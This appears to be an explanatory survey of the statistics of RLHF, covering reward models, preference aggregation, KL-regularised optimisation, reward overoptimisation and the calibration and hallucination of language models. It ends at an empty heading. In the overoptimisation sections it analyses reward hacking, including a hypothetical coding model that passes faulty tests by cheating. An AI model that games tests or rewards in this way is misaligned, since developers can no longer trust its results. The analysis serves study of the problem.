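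The intervals measure uncertainty about the fitted score and can't show whether that score rewards the right things. One of the tied reviews mistakenly says Will Smith plays James Cameron, who produced the film. The winning recipe uses tequila, which makes a different drink from the one requested, though the losing response drifts into an unrelated message about a custom order.

Liu, Lu and Sun also used the lower ends of the intervals to choose among up to 128 responses to a prompt. In 17 of 20 comparisons, the cautious choice scored higher than the ordinary one on a separate reward model. This is some evidence for caution, but that model was also fitted, so it may have the same faults.

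### Three raters and a cycle

A single score can fail even when every rater is careful and consistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Majority preferences among three responses can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for every pair.

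Surveying more people from the same population would reveal the problem but wouldn't change the fit. If 300 raters were split equally among the three rankings, they would divide 200 to 100 on each pair, almost six standard errors from the even split the model predicts.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, leaving ties aside, some reward model can match every majority if and only if there are no such cycles. In a simulation with three responses and random shares of the six possible rankings, about 6 per cent of the populations had a cycle. They also studied what happens with many responses. For a panel of three or more raters and n responses, they proved that

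P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. The proof assumes that raters form their rankings independently, by repeatedly drawing the next-best response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights are the same for every rater and stay within fixed limits.

This theorem is too weak to support the conclusion of Liu, Long and colleagues that reward models are fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences. Under their assumption, the share of the whole population that prefers response i to response j is w_i/(w_i + w_j), where w_i and w_j are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the population's majority preferences contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel about many responses. For a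 fixed set of responses with different weights, adding raters would eventually remove the cycles, and a reward model that left them out would describe the population more accurately. Cycles in the whole population require the kind of disagreement in the three-rater example, and only data can show how common that is.

### The Nash alternative

Nash learning from human feedback replaces scores with the probability that people prefer one response to another. The goal of training is a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the three-rater example, A, B and C each have a probability of one third in this mixture.

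Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, apart from ties, the Nash method settles on a single response only if a majority prefers that response in each pairwise comparison with the others. They also showed that such a winner becomes rare as a fixed panel judges more responses. With three raters and n responses, the probability of having one falls roughly like 1/√n. They present the resulting variety as a way to preserve minority preferences, but variety doesn't ensure that people get what they want. In the three-rater example, each rater gets their least favourite response a third of the time. And if 51 per cent of people want short answers and 49 per cent want long ones, the method gives everyone short answers.

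A reward model can fail to give the majority winner the highest score even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In one example, two raters rank D over E over F, and three rank F over D over E. F beats each of the others by three to two, but D gets the highest fitted score because it wins seven of its ten comparisons and F wins only six. This isn't obviously a mistake, since two of the five raters rank F last and none rank D last.

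### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A developer who pools raters' choices this way is therefore using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

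The five raters illustrate two of the Borda count's known weaknesses. First, the ranking of D and F depends on which other responses the developer includes. If the developer leaves out E, which D always beats, F defeats D by three to two and gets the higher score. Second, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who favour F pretend to rank D last, D wins only four comparisons and F comes first.

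Pooling can also lose information about how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters a great deal to a minority and slightly annoys the rest. Suppose 19 per cent of users gain 1 unit of benefit from seeing it, and the other 81 per cent would gain 0.1 from seeing something else. The grant information has the higher average benefit, 0.19 against 0.081, but loses the vote by 81 to 19. If the minority gained only 0.3 from it, its average benefit would be 0.057 and the alternative would be better, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when each person always picks what benefits them more, even unlimited comparisons can't generally identify the average benefit.

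One proposed method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. It was tested on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Ranking responses by the low end of the estimated range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The method can detect a conflict between raters' criteria that a single score does not show, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give the low end.

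### How much benefit comparisons can lose

People are often inconsistent, and this can reveal something about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, so larger differences lead to more consistent choices. They call the multiplier on those differences β and define a method's distortion as

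(best achievable average utility) / (average utility the method achieves)

in the worst case, with unlimited comparisons.

With β = 5, the students who gain 1 from the grant information choose it 99 per cent of the time, while the others, who gain 0.1 from the alternative, choose the alternative only 62 per cent of the time. The vote is now much closer, but the alternative still wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons. A benefit ten times as large moves the choice rate only about four times as far from 50 per cent, because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. A method that picks the option with the most wins therefore delivers less than half the average benefit available.

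Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. For large β, the Nash method comes close to this limit, whether or not the model has to stay near a reference model. RLHF's distortion is about twice as large or worse without that restriction, and can grow exponentially with β when the restriction applies. It can even be unlimited, depending on how the developer selects pairs.

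These results favour the Nash method, but they describe worst cases, and nobody has shown that real populations come close to them. They also measure success by average utility, which assumes that different people's benefits can be compared. Average utility can also be high when one group is served badly, a problem that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses.

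### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics think that combining preferences better would not fix the underlying problem. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference alone leaves out much of what those values mean. People may also hold values that they can't weigh on a common scale. Suppose someone can't choose between a job near an ill parent and a better job abroad. If the two were equally good, a small pay rise in either job should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it treats options that are chosen equally often as equally good.

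Tan and colleagues also cite a result showing that choices alone cannot distinguish someone who competently pursues their goals from someone who wants the opposite and always fails. The reliability model has the same ambiguity, since reversing the sign of every β and every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts resolve this ambiguity by assuming that most raters are reliable, which is sensible but doesn't come from the comparisons.

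Tan and colleagues would align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards. An admissions adviser, for example, should mention the Pell Grant to a student who might need it, regardless of what most customers prefer. This handles the example better than any of the voting rules. But people also disagree about standards, and someone must decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Someone must also judge whether a response meets the standard, so the approach still depends on raters, who make errors. Tan and colleagues present the paper as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

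Statisticians can reply that their method requires developers to discuss this openly. Liu, Shi and Sun write that the central challenge is "to decide what target should be estimated", and ask whether it should be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised one or a robust aggregate. A developer who had to write down "the average benefit to students, counting each student equally" would soon see that a majority vote doesn't measure it. This defence is good but partial, because every target on their list is some form of utility. A developer could consider them all without asking whether a professional standard would be better. Statistics does allow such a target, since the estimand could be the share of experienced admissions advisers who would approve a response.

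### What more data could settle

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which of two responses do most users prefer? | More comparisons from a random sample of users |
| Do majorities form a cycle? | Many raters for each pair |
| Is a rater careless, or do they have different tastes? | Showing the same rater the same pairs again |
| How much does each user benefit? | Many choices per user, or better, a record of what happened to them |
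| Should a large benefit to a few outweigh a small one to many? | A value choice |
| Whose preferences should count? | A value choice |
| Should the system follow preferences or a standard? | A value choice |

Repeating pairs is an easy test that would improve many preference datasets, because it helps distinguish careless raters, who will often contradict their earlier choices, from raters with unusual tastes, who will mostly repeat them. Measuring benefit is harder, but the admissions company could check whether students who saw the grant information went on to receive aid. That would be much better evidence of benefit than their choice between two responses.

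Better data can also make a value choice unnecessary. If the chatbot asks about family income, it can show the grant information to the students who need it and leave it out for the rest. This works because each answer affects mainly the person who reads it. It wouldn't work for deciding whether a chatbot should explain how to defeat a common door lock. Users might all prefer a full answer, but some of the people at risk of burglary will never use the chatbot, so comparisons between its responses won't include their preferences.

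## What happens when an estimated preference is optimised

A reward model affects users only once a developer trains a language model to score well on it. That training can distort even a perfectly estimated preference. If the estimate has errors, training also favours responses whose scores are mistakenly high.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, the RLHF objective, with the strength of the penalty now written as τ, is

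E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the language model's responses, so the two terms combine into one:

τ · E[ log( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ) / π(y|x) ) ]

Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π*.

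Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply 90 per cent of the time and a thorough one 10 per cent of the time, and the thorough reply scores 2 points higher. With τ = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of the thorough reply by e², so it appears 45 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁴ and the share rises to 86 per cent.

Direct preference optimisation solves the same formula for the reward. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, this gives τ log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences in reward, so a developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

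### Whether this is Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and normalises the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum has this form. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/τ) takes the place of the likelihood, and the optimised model is the posterior.

This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring response every time, even if the scores are perfect, so a chatbot would answer every request for a poem about spring with the same poem. The reading also separates two kinds of failure, because a developer can choose the wrong target distribution or choose the right one and approximate it badly. Sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable responses is then another way to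 reach a posterior, without retraining. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

The Bayesian reading is literal when the requirement is a strict rule. If a chatbot must never swear, the target is the reference model's distribution conditional on not swearing, and all other text keeps its relative probability. With preferences the analogy is looser. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data usually carry more weight when there are more observations. Here the developer sets that weight by choosing τ, and for a given τ the same fitted scores lead to the same optimum however many comparisons went into them. The posterior is a distribution over responses and includes no uncertainty about the scores. The prior is the reference model's distribution, which mostly reflects the text the model has learned to imitate rather than a belief about what people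 want.

The Bayesian reading justifies the form of the objective but not any particular τ, and it doesn't protect against a bad reward model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on settings and doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 60% of people prefer a funny wedding speech and 40% prefer a sentimental one. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log(60/40), or about 0.41, and optimisation multiplies the reference model's odds of a funny speech by 1.5^(1/τ). The table gives the share of funny speeches after optimisation.

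| τ | Reference model even | Reference model 10% funny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

With an even reference model and τ = 1, the optimised model reproduces the split. A smaller τ exaggerates the majority, and at 0.1 the minority's choice nearly disappears. An uneven reference model distorts the split in a different way. In the right-hand column, a τ of about 0.16 would give 60 per cent, but the value needed would change with the prompt.

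Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. They stress that the bias remains even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not remove it. Uneven reference models seem to be normal. When they drew pairs of responses from two small models, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. Length may be part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

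### Matching the split

Xiao and colleagues, who include Su, propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. The new objective is

E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

By the same algebra as before, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. For two responses this is the Bradley–Terry probability, so if the preference between them is 60/40, the model also chooses between them 60/40, regardless of the reference model. The penalty term was derived by solving a differential equation for the penalties that have this property. The solution is −log π, up to terms that don't affect the optimum, and it has no weight to tune.

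The basic version failed on real text because most of the astronomically many possible responses are gibberish, and the objective rewards spreading probability over them. One model answered a question by repeating the word "thank" hundreds of times. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its text, rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344 under the basic version. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

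They tested this version on a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the average KL divergence between the language model's split and the reward model's split on pairs of responses, which is zero when the two match exactly.

| Model | Ordinary RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

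These are reductions of about 30 and 41 per cent, but the match is still poor. A divergence of 1.57 would arise if the language model were certain of a response to which the reward model gave only a 21 per cent share. For Llama, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average response length more than doubled. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve variety. Because the experiments compare the language model with a reward model, they don't show that people found the responses more representative.

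Matching is wrong for questions of fact. If 60 per cent of raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a chatbot should still answer Canberra every time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only where there is no single correct answer, but someone then has to decide which prompts those are. Careless raters cause a related problem. If everyone prefers the same response but picks the other by mistake in one comparison out of ten, a matched model will give the worse response 10 per cent of the time.

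Even on matters of taste, matching may serve users badly. If 60 per cent of users want a funny speech and everyone gets one, 60 per cent are satisfied. If the model chooses at random in the same proportions, 52 per cent are satisfied (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Asking users which they want would do better than either. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the proportions matter a great deal. But a manager who asks a matching model once gets one random answer, and would learn more from a chatbot that reported the split. Matching makes most sense when many outputs together represent a population, as in a simulated survey.

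The method is also sensitive to wording. Suppose the model can write one funny speech and ten slightly different sentimental ones, and 60 per cent of people prefer the funny speech to each sentimental one. The funny speech gets a weight of 0.6 and each sentimental one 0.4, so the model writes the funny speech only 13 per cent of the time.

### Reward hacking as selection on error

So far we have assumed that the scores are correct. In reward hacking, training produces responses whose high scores overstate their quality. This happens partly because selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise them. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will overstate that response's quality by about 2.5 on average, or by about 3.2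 if there are 1,000 responses.

If true quality varies as much across responses as the scoring error does, choosing the highest-scoring response still helps. The top score among 100 responses is then about 3.5 on average, half from real quality and half from error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with errors of this kind, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. Independent noise therefore explains why the chosen response is worse than its score suggests, but not why true quality would fall as the score rises.

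Optimising against a reward model lowers true quality only if the model's errors are concentrated in unusual responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is flattering nonsense with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it above all the others. The quality of the other responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them perfectly.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that nonsense wins | Average true quality of the winner |
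|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

This reward model scores 99.9 per cent of responses correctly, and a test on 500 random ones would probably find no errors. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that the important error is the one on the response the optimiser selects, which can be large even when the average error is small.

### The measured curves

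Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the true score followed

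- d(α − βd) when software picked the best of n responses
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data. (They calculated these distances with the best-of-n formula that later turned out to be only an upper bound, but the error is small when the sampled responses are nearly all different.)

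Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In the most awkward result for the theory, the KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given distance but not the true score. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which accepts the Bayesian reading, also says explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

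Quality also declines under optimisation in methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Neither paper gave a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

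σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. If one response in 1,000 is relevant, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.7. A developer should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

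Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's shape on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. But their theory assumes that the quality of each response is unrelated to that of any other, which leaves out systematic errors that a reward model can learn, such as rewarding length. They also prove that a well-chosen procedure can come within a constant factor of the limit for any K, so in their model the gain can level off without falling. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, most likely the kind of error in the nonsense example.

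### Two chances to be right

Statisticians routinely limit the damage from a misspecified model by combining it with a second model, so that only one of the two has to be right. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply this method to RLHF in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their target is the probability that people prefer a response from the new model to one from the reference model. This probability is well defined even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

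One way to estimate it is to fit a model g of people's choices and average its predictions. Another is to reweight the observed comparisons by w = π/π_ref, so that responses the new model favours count for more. The doubly robust estimate starts with the average prediction and adds a correction from each observed comparison,

½ · [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] · (Z − g)

where Z is 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 otherwise. If g is right, its errors average out to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes whatever bias g has.

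In the wedding speech example, suppose the reference model writes funny and sentimental speeches equally often, and the new model is always funny. Half the time its opponent is also funny and it wins 50 per cent of the time. The other half, its opponent is sentimental and it wins 60 per cent of the time. The true value is therefore 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 per cent. A g that always predicts even odds gives 50 per cent. The weights are 2 for a funny speech and 0 for a sentimental one, and the average correction of 5 points raises the estimate to the correct 55. If g is right but the weights are wrong, the estimate is also 55.

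When both models are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10 per cent cause about as much bias as a single error of 1 per cent. In a test on film reviews where the true answer was known, Xu and colleagues replaced g with random numbers, the reference model with an untuned one, or both. The estimate became accurate with more data as long as one of the two was right, but when both were wrong it hardly improved after 800 comparisons.

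The training results are good but less uniform. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o rated the method's output above that of seven variants of direct preference optimisation in 57.5 to 98.5 per cent of comparisons. On dialogue, the version using a Bradley–Terry model beat standard RLHF 57 per cent of the time and roughly tied with direct preference optimisation.

The method is less reliable for long responses. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens just 5 per cent more probable than the reference model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and one comparison can dominate the estimate. Xu and colleagues cap the weights in practice, which brings back some bias. The theory also assumes that the weights are bounded, so it covers only new models whose responses the reference model could plausibly have generated.

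### Ensembles, pessimism and fresh comparisons

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. If five models made independent errors, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses would be overrated by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a single model. But models trained on the same comparisons will share many errors, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias towards long answers.

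Pessimistic rewards subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each score, similar to the cautious estimates that Zhu and colleagues used. They help only if the uncertainty varies between responses and the developer can measure it. In the example of 100 equally good responses, every score is equally uncertain, so the same response would win.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation. Liu, Lu and Sun's results with cautious selection are consistent with these findings, but like most of this evidence, they rely on another reward model to judge the outputs.

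Collecting new comparisons during training deals with the cause more directly, because raters then see the unusual responses that optimisation has made common. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log k to the true score. Their calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

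### AI judges and automatic checks

Much of this theory concerns human comparisons, while developers now also train on AI judgements and on tasks that a program can check. The formula for the optimum still applies, since its derivation doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Optimisation also still favours responses whose reward is too high because of error. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge does. They report that it can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but any bias in the judge becomes part of the target. They also cite recent work that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of AI ones, a problem well suited to statisticians.

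Automatic checks change the problem more. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, learned partly from rewards based on such checks. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, full optimisation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/τ). With τ = 0.1, a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would then solve it more than 99 per cent of the time. Correct solutions keep their relative frequencies, so preference collapse isn't a concern, and there are no raters to model. The difficulty is finding a correct answer to reward. If the model succeeds once in a million tries, a batch of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly contain none.

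Doubly robust estimation and preference matching help little here. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to estimating rare events. They also note that such checks capture a narrow idea of quality, so developers still need preferences for tone, helpfulness and much of safety.

A check can also be wrong, like the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments. Suppose a coding model solves a problem properly in 1 per cent of attempts and passes the tests by cheating in another 1 per cent. Both earn the same reward, so at the optimum with τ = 0.1 the model cheats about half the time. If developers audited random attempts before training, they would find cheating in one out of 100, but if they audited only the attempts that passed, they would find it in half of them, early enough to fix the tests. Developers can check a learned reward model in the same way, by having people read the responses with the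 highest scores.

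## Whether a model's confidence can be trusted

A reward model's scores guide the developer, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose sees only the answer. To decide whether to check it, they need to know how likely it is to be right. They can judge this from the model's confidence if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

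### From weather forecasts to language models

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this requires only a record of the forecasts and the weather.

Testing whether a language model's confidence can be trusted requires a record of its confidence in each answer and the mark each answer received. The confidence can come from the model's token probabilities, from a figure it writes ("I am 80% sure"), or from behaviour such as hedging and declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that these measures can differ. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when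 its written figures are not, and users normally see only the text.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. An analyst sorts N answers into bins by confidence and computes

Σ (answers in bin / N) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 60 per cent confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, and their weighted average is 8 points, or 0.08. Small bins, or groups of answers with similar confidence, inflate this average. With ten answers in a 70 per cent bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 11 points by chance.

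The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A lower score is better, and only the first term depends on p, so the model does best by reporting p = q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Other reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were |p − y|, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would be penalised 0.42 on average for reporting 70 per cent but only 0.30 for reporting 100 per cent, so the score would reward exaggeration.

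The Brier score also penalises confidence that is calibrated but uninformative. Suppose two models are each right 70 per cent of the time. One always reports 70 per cent. The other reports 95 per cent on half the questions and 45 per cent on the rest, and its accuracy on each half matches. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. The first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second about 0.15.

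### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the calibration error of the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

The formula for the optimum of reward training suggests why. Suppose that on a large group of similar questions, a calibrated model gives its first choice a probability of 70 per cent and each of three others 10 per cent. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first choice earns an average reward of 0.7 and the others 0.1. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first choice over each other answer by e⁶, or about 400. The model now picks its first choice 99.9 per cent of the time, but that choice is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Picking the most likely answer is sensible,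 but the model's probability for it no longer matches its chance of being right. Xiao and others (2025), a group that again includes Su, likewise attribute overconfidence after preference training to preference collapse, and propose further fine-tuning to correct it.

It is hard to tell how much post-training harms calibration in today's models, because companies have mostly stopped publishing before-and-after comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

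Outsiders can still test the finished models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked several models to state their confidence in their answers to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The calibration error, measured with a smoothed metric that does not group answers into bins, was 0.098 for GPT-5, 0.200 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, 0.307 for Grok 4 and 0.451 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was the most accurate of these, at 54.5 per cent. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1, as they would if its stated confidence were nearly 100 per cent for every answer. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the results show that post-training does not inevitably produce poor calibration.

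### Why a calibrated base model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied a different kind of calibration in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that a base model calibrated in this sense must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

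That share comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose someone has a large pile of documents, each stating one fact, and wants to know how likely the next document is to state a fact not in the pile. If they take one document out at random, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next document's fact will be new.

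If that chance is 20 per cent, a calibrated model must give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements absent from its training data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. The exact result is that, with probability at least 99 per cent,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300·F/H − 7/√n

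Here m is the share of facts seen once, c is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of documents. Suppose a million documents each describe a lunch, 200,000 of the lunches appear only once, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model invents at least 19.3 per cent of the lunches it describes.

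The bound is close to the best possible. A crude program could repeat facts from its training data 80 per cent of the time and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. It would be almost calibrated and would state falsehoods at most 20 per cent of the time.

The theorem also shows which errors need another explanation. Articles and books usually appear many times in the training data, in lists of references and on their authors' websites, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. The same applies to errors in sums, which follow rules that a model can learn.

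### How much the theorem explains

The proof assumes a very simple world. The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, they contain no errors, and each states at most one fact. There are no prompts, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common.

Without the assumption that they are equally common, the third term is n times larger. In the lunch example it becomes 300, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) notes the same problem with large training collections and derives further lower bounds to complement the original.

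Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, removed one limitation by adding prompts and the answer "I don't know". They turn any language model into a classifier that labels a response valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They then test the classifier on a mixture of half valid responses and half random errors. Apart from two correction terms that are usually small,

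rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate

If the classifier fails to recognise 20 per cent of the valid responses and makes no other mistakes, it is wrong on 10 per cent of the mixture, and the language model must make errors at least 20 per cent of the time. This version also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out as it reasons, counts correctly.

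Experiments support a general relationship between hallucination, facts seen once in training and miscalibration, but Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that its strength varied considerably with the type and size of the model and with the data. Nobody could therefore predict a commercial model's error rate by counting rare facts, even with access to its training data.

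A model may also get an answer wrong when it has the relevant information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of being asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers also asked 2,925 questions that required choosing between two similar scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 per cent across eight configurations of leading models, and models made many of these errors even when they could correctly answer separate questions about the deciding facts. Counting facts seen once does not measure this kind of error.

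In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a special sense. They compare how often a model writes a statement with how common that statement is in the source of the training data. Users care whether a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that answered every question about a stranger's lunch with "I don't know" would mislead nobody, but it would be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because people rarely write that. They also write that hallucination is not inevitable, and expect post-training to reduce it.

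### Grading that rewards guessing

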